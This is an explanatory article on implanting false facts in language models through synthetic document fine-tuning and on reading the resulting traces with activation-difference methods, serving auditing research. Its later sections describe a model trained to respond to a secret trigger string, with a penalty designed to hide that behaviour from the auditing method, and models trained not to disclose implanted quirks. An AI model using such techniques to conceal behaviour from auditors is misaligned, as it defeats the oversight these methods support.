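# Why facts implanted by narrow fine-tuning can be too easy to elicit from language models

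## Why researchers implant facts, and how an implanted fact can be too easy to find

An elicitation benchmark tests how well a method recovers something that a language model knows but does not readily state. Black-box methods only converse with the model, while white-box methods read or change the numbers inside it while it runs. Developers want to use these methods for auditing, to find a hidden goal or a strange belief before they release the model to the public.

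Scoring such a method requires an answer key, and there usually isn't one for knowledge that a model acquired in ordinary training, because nobody records what the model learned from its enormous body of training text. Suppose a method reports that a model associates a certain drug with a certain side effect, and the model never mentions this on its own. An auditor can't easily tell whether the report is correct. Misses are even harder to assess, because nobody can count what a method failed to find without knowing what was there.

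So researchers implant the fact themselves. They train a finished model further until it behaves as though some claim were true, then test whether a method, or a team of people, can find the claim without being told what it is. A model deliberately trained to have a known fact, preference or behaviour is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The implanted fact is usually false, because a method should get no credit for finding a fact that the model already held or could have guessed. Models can sometimes guess false facts too. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) invented false versions of news events from after the date at which a model's training text ends. One was the safe landing of a Jeju Air flight that in fact crashed in December 2024. Models with no extra training sometimes scored high on these false versions,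 probably because the real events were so surprising that the false ones seemed more likely.

### Some terms from training

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer puts out a long list of numbers, the residual activation, which the next layer takes as its input. Write h(ℓ, j) for the residual activation of layer ℓ at position j. If the same text goes through a fine-tuned model and through the reference model (the model before the implanting step), subtracting one from the other gives the activation difference:

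δ(ℓ, j) = h_fine-tuned(ℓ, j) − h_reference(ℓ, j)

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied collection of text. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn that predictor into a usable assistant. It typically includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on chosen examples to make similar text more probable. It often also includes preference training, which uses pairs of responses with the better one labelled. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

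Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a small correction to it, so the model computes with W + BA. The rank, which is the width of the thin side, limits how complicated the correction can be.

Narrow fine-tuning means training a finished model further on data about only one topic or behaviour. Researchers nearly always implant facts this way.

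### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

Researchers usually implant a false fact through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which a language model writes many documents that treat the fact as true and the target model trains on them. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the pipeline in detail. Their false facts include bad tips for baking cakes, such as baking at 450°F with frozen butter instead of at 350°F with butter at room temperature.

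1. The researchers supply a "universe context", a description of a world in which the false claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers recommend 450 degrees, and they also put a quarter cup of vanilla extract in the batter. The extra detail has a job. As Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, point out, a bare claim leaves its consequences open: if gravity followed an inverse cube law, would the Earth's year have a different length?
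2. From the universe context comes a short set of key facts, such as "bake at 450 degrees".
3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms kinds of document that might mention it (a textbook, a news article, an academic paper), turns each kind into specific ideas, and writes several documents for each idea.
4. The language model criticises and rewrites every document. Wang and colleagues first reported a large benefit from this step. In June 2025 they corrected themselves: a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, and with the bug fixed the rewriting helps more modestly.
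5. The target model trains on the result as if it were more pretraining text. A typical run uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, so some 20 million tokens about one small subject.

The fine-tuned model gives the false advice in conversation even if none of these documents is a conversation. It also uses the false facts in its reasoning. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model with the cake facts to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore how hot they run, the model reasoned from the false temperature.

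Other methods of making a model assert something false take less work, and the same team compared them with SDF on 24 facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Putting the claim in the prompt worked well until someone argued with the model, which then often gave up the claim. When the team edited the weights directly, one association at a time, the change mostly failed to carry over to related questions. SDF did better on both counts, though it worked less reliably for facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world. Both teams class the cake tips as egregiously false, so they are a hard case for SDF.

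This is attractive for testing elicitation because researchers know the fact, it has consequences, and the model maintains it when challenged. The problem is that training on 20 million tokens about baking might also change the model in other ways.

### How the problem came to light

Stewart Slocum, who led the work on *Believe It or Not*, wanted to use SDF to build testbeds for auditing. But the models sometimes mentioned the implanted facts in loosely related conversations, so an auditor could discover them by chance just by chatting for a while. Two colleagues, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, then made a quick check with the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate activations into words by applying the model's own output layer to them. The false fact showed up in the activations before anyone had asked about anything related to it. When Slocum's team trained new models on a mixture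 of synthetic documents and generic text, the models still believed the fact, and it seemed to come up less where it wasn't relevant.

That informal check grew into a full study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers could identify the topic of narrow fine-tuning from the model's activations on unrelated web text, but broad training of the kind used to make a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

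Slocum and colleagues measured how often models bring up an implanted subject in conversation. One of their implanted facts was a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which its trials had gone very well and the American regulator's approval was unanimous. They asked the model questions that were closely or distantly related to this subject and counted any mention of the drug or the committee vote, true or false. The model could bring up Relyvrio even when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. After plain SDF, models mentioned the implanted subject much more often than the original model did. The team's recommended recipe mixes in an equal amount of ordinary web text and starts each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which the model sees but does not learn to produce. This cut the mentions substantially but not to the original level,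 and the team warns that auditing games "may become artificially easy" as a result.

Intrusion of this kind is one of several ways in which narrow fine-tuning differs from how AI companies train a model on a broad mixture of data. Narrow fine-tuning is also underspecified. Its training loss covers only the narrow data, so it doesn't constrain behaviour elsewhere, and oddities can appear that a broad mixture would have penalised. Narrowly trained behaviours may also be more fragile, surviving changes of context less well and extending less well to related tasks than conventionally learned ones. This is more a suspicion than an established fact, and the bakery budget suggests that SDF at its best is not especially fragile. More technical differences include the order in which the data arrive, interactions between different data, the leftover state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates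 the weights) and the use of LoRA.

These differences can affect a benchmark score in opposite directions. Fragility could make an implanted fact harder to elicit than an ordinary one if the method involves questioning the model in a setting very different from the training documents, while the intrusion makes the fact easier to elicit.

### Firmness, frequency and salience

Describing a fact as implanted "too strongly" mixes up three properties that can vary separately: how firmly the model holds the fact, how often the model outputs it, and how active the fact is when it is irrelevant.

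Slocum and colleagues measure firmness, which they call belief depth, by checking whether the model applies the fact in indirectly related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the false claim the way they represent true statements. Wang and colleagues used several question formats. In the most demanding one, the model sees both the true and the false universe contexts and has to choose which is more likely to be right. Minder and colleagues average the results of that comparison, a two-option multiple-choice test and an open-ended question into a False Fact Alignment (FFA) score. A cake model with a high FFA score picks 450 degrees over 350, recommends 450 when asked for advice, and chooses the false context even when it also sees the true one.

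A model can state an implanted fact often but abandon it easily. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used this law to solve a physics problem, but it identified the real law when it was shown both and asked to choose.

Elicitation researchers are interested in the reverse combination, a fact that the model holds but seldom mentions. SDF alone doesn't produce this reticence, since a cake model will answer "450" when anyone asks about oven temperatures. The fact is hard to elicit only if the auditor doesn't know to ask about cakes, or if the researchers train the model further to keep quiet. Slocum and colleagues cite an auditing game that used such further training. Its designers combined SDF with reinforcement learning to give models quirks that the models would not disclose.

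Salience is how strongly a fact is active in a model when nothing in the input calls for it. Any decent model has firmly learned that water boils at 100°C at sea level and says so when asked, but that fact presumably plays no part when the model drafts a cover letter. In a model with highly salient facts about cake, baking is active even during the cover letter, and sometimes appears in the text. Users notice only what appears in the text, but the internal activity also matters because white-box methods can detect it even when it never reaches the output.

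The best evidence that salience differs from firmness of belief comes from an experiment on introspection. Slocum and colleagues told their models that someone had recently fine-tuned them on some information, and asked them to identify it. One version of the question described the information as false and the other as true. The models named the implanted fact at similar rates in both versions. If their answers had depended on whether they treated the fact as true, the rates should have differed. The simplest reading is that the models named whatever was most active. The tag and the added web text also support the distinction, since together they reduced salience considerably and left belief in the facts largely intact.

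### The confound

With everything else held fixed, the score a method gets on a fact can depend on how salient the fact is. A benchmark made of implanted facts measures the score at whatever salience the implanting happened to produce. Someone who wants to use the method on an ordinary model needs the score at the salience of knowledge acquired in ordinary training. The benchmark score is a good guide to that score if the two levels of salience are close, or if the method's score hardly changes between them. Otherwise, the benchmark score reflects both the power of the method and the salience of the fact, and we can't separate the two from the score alone.

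The second condition sometimes holds. Asking "At what temperature should I bake a cake?" works almost equally well whether or not baking is also active when the model writes cover letters, because the question itself elicits the fact. But an auditor who knows to ask about cakes already knows most of what the audit is meant to find. The useful methods are those that search without knowing the subject, and they would benefit most from a subject that is active everywhere.

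An implanted fact that is too easy to find can distort a benchmark even when the benchmark only compares methods with each other on the same facts. Suppose one method averages activations over random text and reports whatever topic stands out, while a second questions the model on one subject after another. To use invented numbers, the first might succeed in 90 runs out of 100 on a highly salient cake fact, and the second in 40. If the fact's salience were more ordinary, the first might succeed in 5 and the second in 35. A benchmark that used the highly salient fact would then rank the first method higher, even though the second works better at ordinary salience.

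Besides salience, the style of the training documents can give an implanted fact away. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs often brought out the implanted fact. They traced this to the documents' use of words expressing surprise, which were far more common than in ordinary web text. A builder can fix this by telling the model that writes the documents to present 450 degrees as nothing unusual. Salience is harder to fix, because the 40,000 documents are still about cakes even when they are written calmly.

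## Measuring how readable an implanted fact is in a model's activations

Comparing the fine-tuned model's activations with the reference model's on unrelated text measures salience more directly than counting stray mentions of cake in conversation. Researchers call this kind of before-and-after comparison model diffing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced a deliberately simple version, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the activation differences over many texts and turns the average into words.

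### From two models to one average

ADL starts from 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Both models process the opening of each sample, and the researchers record the residual activation at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They average the activation differences over the samples, keeping the five positions apart:

δ̄(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_fine-tuned(ℓ, j; xᵢ) − h_reference(ℓ, j; xᵢ)]

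Here xᵢ is the i-th text, N is 10,000, ℓ is half the number of layers (rounded down), and j runs from 0 to 4. This gives five vectors for each fine-tuned model.

A five-token opening like "The company announced on Tuesday" could belong to an article about almost anything, so if baking shows up in the measurement, the text isn't the reason. Short openings also take little compute, because a model's activation at one position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so neither model has to process anything past the fifth token. The whole measurement takes 50,000 tokens per model, about as much text as 100 of the 40,000 documents in a typical SDF run.

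The averaging makes ADL very sensitive. Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning pushed every activation 0.1 units along one direction in activation space, such as the one that represents baking. Suppose also that the difference between the two models varies from text to text for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. On a single text, the push is a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect. But the standard error of an average over N texts is 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 texts, so the push is ten standard errors from zero. With only 100 texts, it would be one standard error and could easily be mistaken for noise.

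Averaging also hides changes that depend on the text. For example, a second change might be ten times as large, a full unit, but appear only on text about baking. If one sample in 1,000 is about baking, this change adds 0.001 to the average, a tenth of a standard error, and ADL would miss it. ADL is therefore well suited to measuring salience, because a fact that becomes active only on relevant text adds almost nothing to the average, however firmly it is implanted.

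Real fine-tuning produces both kinds of change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how far activations moved in models trained to play a word-guessing game, 20 for each original model. The activations moved roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. ADL uses only the smaller movement on neutral text, and only the part of it that stays the same across texts.

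### Turning the average into words

The averages are lists of a thousand or more numbers, so they need decoding. One way to do it is the logit lens, which gave the first hint of the problem in Slocum's models:

p = softmax(W · norm(δ̄(j)))

W is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary at the end of a normal run, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before W, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A high probability for "cake" means that the average difference points in the direction the model's last layer would use to output "cake".

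The weakness is that the vector comes from the middle layer, and the model may represent baking along a different direction by the final layer because the layers in between can rotate and mix their inputs. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt ADL to compare it with other diffing methods, and they list the known failures of the logit lens. Its readouts are biased towards certain tokens and unreliable in early layers, and it doesn't work at all on some older models (BLOOM and OPT).

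Patchscope avoids this problem by using the model itself to do the translation. The researchers write a prompt made of repetitions, in which "man" maps to "man", "1135" to "1135" and "hello" to "hello", followed by a lone question mark. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes next. At the question mark, the researchers replace the middle-layer activation with λ · δ̄(j), where λ is a scaling factor, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the vector encodes baking, the model should continue the pattern by predicting a word related to baking.

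The example words in the prompt influence the predictions, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only the tokens that rank among the top 16,384 for all three. The results also depend heavily on λ. The researchers first rescale δ̄(j) to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, leaving out the first three positions, where activations are often abnormally long. They then try 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, compares the resulting token lists ten at a time, picks the value from each group that yields the largest set of tokens with related meanings, and then chooses among the three winners. It isn't told what the fine-tuning was about, so its choice may be biased towards lists with a theme but should not be biased towards cakes in particular.

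In the test with the cake facts on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the top Patchscope token was "Culinary", with about half of the probability. "Masterful" and the Korean words for art and science ranked lower. The output is often messier. For a model trained to love cats, about 95% of the probability went to an arrow, a symbol from the prompt, though "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten.

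### Adding the average back

ADL's third readout is generated text. The researchers steer the fine-tuned model by adding α · δ̄(j) to its middle-layer activation at every token position while it answers a prompt. This exaggerates whatever the average difference encodes. They use a binary search between 0 and 100 to find the largest α that still gives coherent text. At each step the model writes ten answers, and α passes if GPT-5 nano, another small OpenAI model, judges at least eight of them coherent. They repeat the search on two more prompts and use the average of the three results.

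The test prompts are unrelated to the training. One asks for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When steered, the Gemma cake model gave an answer headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". A model trained on reckless financial advice began with "Triple the risk to make returns?" To measure how closely the answers resembled the training documents, the researchers turned the answers and 500 of the documents into embeddings, which are vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together. The steered answers were much closer to the training documents than the unsteered answers.

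None of these readouts depends on the length of the average difference. Patchscope and steering both rescale the vector to a standard length before searching for a multiplier, and the normalisation step in the logit lens has the same effect. ADL therefore shows how clearly the average difference points at a subject, but gives little information about how far fine-tuning moved the activations in that direction. A separate experiment shows that this shift affects the model's predictions, since removing it makes the model worse at predicting its training documents. Someone comparing two ways of implanting a fact would do well to also record the length of δ̄(j) relative to a normal activation, because a recipe that halved the shift without changing its direction could get the same ADL score.

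### Scoring the words

To score a readout, the researchers take its 20 most probable tokens and have GPT-5 mini mark each one as relevant or irrelevant to the fine-tuning. Unlike the judge that chooses λ, this grader is given a description of what the model learned and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English words. It is instructed to accept fragments of relevant words and reject generic ones. It marks each list three times in shuffled order, and a token passes only if it is marked relevant every time. Token relevance is the share of the 20 tokens that pass, and the researchers report the highest share among the five positions. If 12 of the 20 tokens at the best position are baking words, the score is 60%.

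Picking the best of five positions inflates any score, so the researchers also scored two baseline vectors the same way. These were the reference model's average activation and the fine-tuned model's average activation, without subtracting one from the other. Patchscope runs on the fine-tuned model, and a model just trained on 20 million tokens about baking might produce baking words whatever vector it received. The baselines also help detect this problem, because it would raise their scores as well.

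In one case, a baseline was high for a different reason. The implanted fact was that programmers commonly get sloppy code past reviewers by marking it "ignore below". On Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope returned programming words at the first position even for the reference model's activations. The researchers left this case out of their summary of the token results because the grader was counting words unrelated to the implanting.

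Token relevance detects the topic but doesn't show whether the false claim itself is present. "Oven" counts as relevant whether the model recommends 450°F or 350°F, and a model trained on 40,000 documents of sound baking advice would presumably score about as well. We need a different kind of test to find out whether someone can infer the claim from the trace.

### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues applied all this to 33 model organisms of four kinds:

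- Twenty have a false fact implanted by SDF. There are five facts (the cake tips, the ALS drug, the "ignore below" comment, a Kansas referendum on abortion and the chemistry of Roman concrete), each in four models: Qwen3 1.7B and 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper's main text sometimes gives the last as 8B, but Llama 3.2 has no such size, and the appendices say 1B.
- Six show emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. The advice concerns medicine, extreme sports or finance, and the models are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.
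- Six play Taboo, a game in which the model hides a word and gives hints so that the user can guess it. They are versions of Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 9B.
- One, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, came to love cats through subliminal learning. Its training data consisted only of number sequences, which nonetheless produced the preference.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant, depending on the kind of organism and the model, and the baselines were far lower. The logit lens showed the same pattern more weakly. The cat model is the most surprising case, because its training data was made of numbers and can't have supplied words like "kitty". This is only one model, but it suggests that the trace can reflect what a model has learned as well as the most common words in its training data.

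In the more demanding test, a GPT-5 agent had to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent received the Patchscope and logit lens tokens for the five positions, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then question the models, and each interaction sent a single prompt to both the fine-tuned model and the reference model. The researchers told the agent how to read ADL output but gave no hint about possible subjects.

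For comparison, a chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could also question both models. It had everything the other agent had except access to the models' internals. Its largest budget was 50 interactions.

GPT-5 mini graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5, using a rubric for each kind of organism. For an implanted fact, a 2 requires only the rough topic, while a 3 requires the exact topic and at least one key fact in general terms. The description of the cake model lists seven key facts, so a 4 roughly requires two of them in general terms or one exactly, such as "preheat the oven to 450°F". A 5 roughly requires six in at least general terms, with two of them exact. The other rubrics are similar. For a Taboo model, a guess close to the hidden word gets a 2, and naming both the game and the word gets a 5.

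The researchers ran the main experiment five times per model and averaged the grades. They also ran the whole test once with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent that doesn't reason at length before answering.

| Agent's information | GPT-5: grade 2 or more | GPT-5: grade 4 or more | GPT-5 Chat: grade 2 or more | GPT-5 Chat: grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL output, no interactions | 82% | 24% | 94% | 39% |
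| ADL output, 5 interactions | 91% | 30% | 97% | 60% |
| Chat only, 50 interactions | 39% | 1% | 12% | 6% |

With ADL output and five questions, the GPT-5 agent identified at least the broad objective for 30 of the 33 models. The chat-only agent, with fifty questions and no ADL output, did so for 39% of them. An agent with ADL output that asked no questions succeeded twice as often as the chat-only agent. In a statistical model of the grades, which also covered Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and two other graders, access to ADL output had the largest effect, and the choice of agent or grader had no clear effect.

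The grades of 4 and above need more care. According to the paper's abstract, the agent with ADL output is over 30 times better at identifying specific details, a figure that comes from dividing 30% by 1%. But 1% of 33 models is a third of a model, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, and very few of them. With GPT-5 Chat the ratio is ten. It's safe to conclude that a chat-only agent hardly ever identifies the details, but the exact multiple means little. The scoring may also partly explain the weaker agent's apparently better results, since averaging five runs pulls grades towards the middle, while using a single run doesn't.

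In the same column, the GPT-5 agent scored below 4 on 70% of the models, even with ADL output and five questions. Its description of the Gemma cake model mentioned technical culinary instruction, recipes and "professional dessert" protocols, and earned a 3. So the trace usually reveals the subject, but much less often the particular claims. Revealing the subject is still a serious problem for an elicitation benchmark, because an auditor who suspects cakes only has to ask about oven temperature.

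### Does the trace depend on how one looks for it?

Several of ADL's settings are arbitrary, so the researchers varied them. They looked at token positions up to 128 for implanted facts in the three small models. The most informative position differed between models, and later positions generally carried less information, though they still carried some. An agent that saw only one position did about equally well with any of the first few, but its results were more erratic at later positions.

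The two readouts work best at different layers. On three of the implanted facts, the researchers repeated the analysis a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the network, and at the last layer. The tokens became more relevant with depth and were clearest at the last layer, while steering worked best from the middle. The middle layer is a compromise that gives usable results for both.

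Most of the organisms were trained with LoRA, but its low-rank updates do not cause the trace. When the researchers retrained three small models with full fine-tuning, the trace was slightly stronger. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, it was so strong that words related to baking could be read from the model's average activation without subtracting another model's activation. An auditor could therefore have found the topic of that model's training without a reference model.

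In the main experiments, the reference is a finished chat model, so the difference in activations reflects only the implanting. A real auditor may only have the base model from before chat training. The last check therefore compared Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, each with the five implanted facts, against their base versions, so that the difference reflected all of post-training as well as the implanting. The trace of the facts was weaker in the tokens and the steered text, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly.

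### Broader training leaves much less

The argument against benchmarks built on implanted facts depends on narrow fine-tuning leaving more readable traces of this kind than broader training does, and the evidence for that difference is uneven. If all training left such traces, implanted facts would be no easier to find than anything else a model learns, and the benchmarks would be fair.

Minder and colleagues applied the same token and steering measures to chat training, the broadest case, by comparing the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The companies haven't released the training data, so the researchers substituted an open collection of chat examples and gave the grader a generic description of post-training. The activation difference did no better than the baselines except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as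 relevant, phrases like "on this basis" and "under the circumstance". Without the training data, nobody can tell whether the tokens are meaningful.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Chat training has no subject, so it's hard to say which tokens would be relevant. When the fine-tuning was chat training, the grader's instructions also excluded general chat words such as "user", which pushes the score towards zero. The steering measure is limited too, because a chat model's ordinary answers already resemble chat data and steering can't make them much more similar. The comparison against the base models is better evidence, because the agent could describe anything it noticed in a difference that contained both kinds of training, and it still found the implanted subject.

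The semi-narrow case is also more informative, because its subjects have distinctive vocabularies. The researchers took three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that handles images as well as text. Another team had adapted them for practical use, one to answer questions about food pictures, one about biomedical images and one about satellite and aerial photographs. If these models had carried a trace like the cake model's, words for food or anatomy should have appeared among the tokens. They almost never did, though steering still showed a small effect. The training examples for these models were also less alike than the documents in an SDF run.

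The ADL output still carried some information, since an agent with that output and no interactions with the models clearly beat the chat-only agent with 50. Oddly, when allowed five interactions, it did only about as well as the chat-only agents. In the transcripts, agents often got the right idea from the ADL output and then lost it while questioning the models. They couldn't send images, so they wrote about imaginary pictures and asked the models to describe them, and the original and fine-tuned models answered alike. The researchers found by hand that a much simpler prompt works. Given "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, the original model usually declines, while the fine-tuned one often describes a picture like those in its training data.

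The food model has a faint trace and the cake model a strong one, which suggests that broader training data weakens the trace. But the food model also has a different base model and learned from pictures, while the test used only text. Experiments that keep the fact and the model fixed and vary only the amount of unrelated training data give a cleaner comparison, and they also find that more varied data weakens the trace.

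### How far to trust a reading

Language models do the grading at nearly every stage of ADL's evaluation. When GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the relevance of the same tokens, their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5 mini was the most lenient of the three and Claude Haiku 4.5 the strictest. The figures of 20% to 80% come from GPT-5 mini, so a stricter grader would have given lower ones. With all three graders, though, the activation difference yielded far more relevant tokens than the baselines did. Relevance scores can therefore be used to compare models under one grader, but comparing them across studies that used different graders is risky. Agreement was lower, at 0.55, on which value of λ gives the most coherent list. It was 0.81 on the final grades for the agents' descriptions,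 which is one reason to give those grades more weight.

The chat-only agent succeeded on 39% of the models overall, but its results varied a good deal between kinds of organism. It did very well on the six Taboo models, because they openly play their game with anyone who talks to them. Since 39% of 33 is about 13 models, these six could account for nearly half of its successes. Reading activations adds little when a model reveals what it was trained to do in conversation, so ADL's advantage on the other kinds of organism is probably larger than the overall figures suggest.

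A more basic limit is that ADL needs a reference model, an earlier version without the fact, and the auditor needs the weights of both. The check against base models shows that the reference needn't be the model's immediate predecessor. But no such version exists for something a model learned in pretraining, such as the boiling point of water, so ADL can't put implanted and ordinary facts on the same scale. Chat training and the food model serve as stand-ins for ordinary learning because models from before and after the training are available. The only readout that applies equally to both kinds of fact is the baseline without subtraction, the model's own average activation. If an implanted subject shows up there, as it did in the fully fine-tuned Gemma, it is far too salient.

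A low ADL score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model can pass an ADL check and still carry a trace that another simple method can find. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of ADL's designers, compare the two models' output scores instead of their activations. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token makes the list. A token can appear on thousands of these lists and still be too improbable for the model ever to write. Using the same kind of relevance grader and investigating agent as the ADL study, they found more relevant tokens than ADL did, and their agent earned higher grades, both when the training was purely narrow and when it included unrelated text. They attribute the gap to ADL's need for a very salient signal.

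Training can also be designed to remove the trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales only when the prompt contained a secret string. Without the string, it mentioned whales in 0% of its answers, yet a whale word still ranked first in ADL's logit lens readout at one or more layers. They then trained a second version to bring up whales in response to the string, but added a penalty on whale words in answers to ordinary prompts. Across layers, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 131st place to 13,983rd out of about 72,600. ADL can only find what shows up on ordinary text, so it may miss much of what a model has learned.

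## Why narrow training leaves a readable trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns something that holds for its training data but not elsewhere. All 40,000 documents in the cake dataset are about cakes, so a model will predict them better if it is biased towards baking in everything it writes. The dataset contains no text on other subjects, where this bias would make the model's predictions worse.

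Training lowers the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a fifth of the words in the cake documents are baking words, compared with one in a hundred in ordinary text, and the model starts by giving baking words a total probability of 1% everywhere. If a constant push towards baking raises this to 20%, the average loss falls by 0.43 per word on the cake documents and rises by 0.18 per word on ordinary text. When the model is trained only on cake documents, the loss being lowered doesn't include that rise.

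The model could also learn a conditional rule that favours baking only when the text seems to be about baking. This would avoid making its predictions worse on ordinary text. But the rule would predict the cake documents no better than a constant push towards baking, and the model would have to learn when to apply it.

The example exaggerates the gain, because a starting probability of 1% is realistic only for the first few words of a document. Once the text has mentioned flour and an oven, the original model already gives baking words a high probability, so a constant push raises that probability less.

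The researchers expect the push to start with the first batch, since every batch reinforces it. If ordinary text is mixed in from the start, a strong constant push is no longer the best solution, so mixing tests the hypothesis and may also fix the problem.

Adding the average activation difference to the reference model, which had never seen the cake documents, made it write scientific-sounding documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts. This fits the hypothesis, because a push that helps everywhere would encode the subject and style that all the documents share, rather than any one false tip, which appears in only some of them. The hypothesis would also explain why the investigating agent usually found the topic but found the particular claims much less often.

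### Removing the push and measuring the loss

If the push helps the model predict the cake documents, removing it should raise the loss on them. If the push is overfitting, removing it should lower the loss on ordinary text. To test both predictions, Minder and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model and the reference model on the same text. At every position in the middle layer, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference δ̄ and replaced it with the corresponding part of the reference model's activation:

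h̃ = P · h_reference + (I − P) · h_fine-tuned, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

Multiplying a vector by the matrix P keeps only the vector's component along δ̄, and multiplying by I − P keeps the rest. The remaining layers then run as usual from h̃. The causal effect is the loss with this swap minus the loss without it, so a positive number means the swap made the model worse.

Two dimensions are enough to show how the swap works, although real activations have a thousand or more. Let δ̄ = (1, 1). Then ‖δ̄‖² = 2, and all four entries of P are ½. Suppose that at some position the reference model's activation is (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (5, 1).

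- The part of the fine-tuned activation along δ̄ is P · (5, 1) = (3, 3), which leaves (2, −2).
- The part of the reference activation along δ̄ is P · (2, 0) = (1, 1).
- The swapped activation is (1, 1) + (2, −2) = (3, −1).

Fine-tuning had moved the activation by (3, 1). The swap undoes the part of that change along δ̄, which is (2, 2), and keeps the remaining (1, −1). Deleting everything along δ̄ would have left an activation of (2, −2), and would also have removed the (1, 1) that was there before fine-tuning. The model might then make errors for reasons unrelated to the implanted fact.

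The researchers ran this test on three models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B) and averaged the results over three implanted facts. On the documents used to implant the facts, the swap clearly raised the loss in all three models. On ordinary pretraining text, it lowered the loss in Qwen and Llama, as the overfitting hypothesis predicts, but raised it slightly in Gemma.

These numbers need a baseline, because swapping activations along any direction might do some damage. A random direction would be too easy to beat. Later layers respond to only some directions in activation space, and a random vector may lie mostly outside them, so swapping along it would do almost nothing. The researchers instead ran the reference model on chat text and took the difference between the activations at two randomly chosen token positions. Both activations come from the model's own computation, so their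 difference probably lies in directions the model uses. Across 64 such differences, the average effect was close to zero, though still larger than for random vectors.

Gemma had a higher baseline than the other two models. According to the researchers, fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that restoring the old values along any direction was disruptive. The slight rise on ordinary text was about as large as this baseline, so it isn't evidence for or against overfitting. Removing the push may have helped Gemma about as much as the swap itself harmed it. On the implanting documents, the effect in Gemma was far above the baseline.

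The test's result on ordinary text is stronger evidence than its result on cake documents. The swap removes every change that fine-tuning made along δ̄, including any that appears only on text about baking, so a model with a purely conditional rule might also get worse at predicting cake documents. The baseline doesn't rule this out, because it controls for how sensitive the model is to a direction but not for how far fine-tuning moved the activations along it. The fall in loss on ordinary text is harder to explain in any other way, since a merely disruptive swap would raise the loss, but that result comes from two small models.

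When the researchers repeated the test on models trained with twice as much unrelated text as implanting documents, the effect on the implanting documents was about half as large. These models had trained for three times as many steps and so had moved further from the reference model. That should have made the swap more disruptive, so the push itself may have weakened by more than half. The swap now slightly raised the loss on ordinary text. The researchers attribute this to the average difference also reflecting what these models learned from the ordinary text.

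In another experiment, the researchers tried to block the push during training. They trained new models on the same three facts and, at every step, removed the part of the middle layer's activations that lay along the average differences at the first five positions. This reduced the trace only modestly, and the investigating agent's grades suggested a real improvement in just one of the three models. The result is compatible with the overfitting hypothesis, because a push towards baking still lowers the loss on the documents, and training may produce it along other directions or in other layers.

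### Is the push the same on every text?

ADL's averaging removes most context-dependent effects, but the push could still vary with position. To check, the researchers compared the average differences at the first 256 positions in a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on the cake facts. The first position stood out, but the differences after it soon settled into nearly the same direction.

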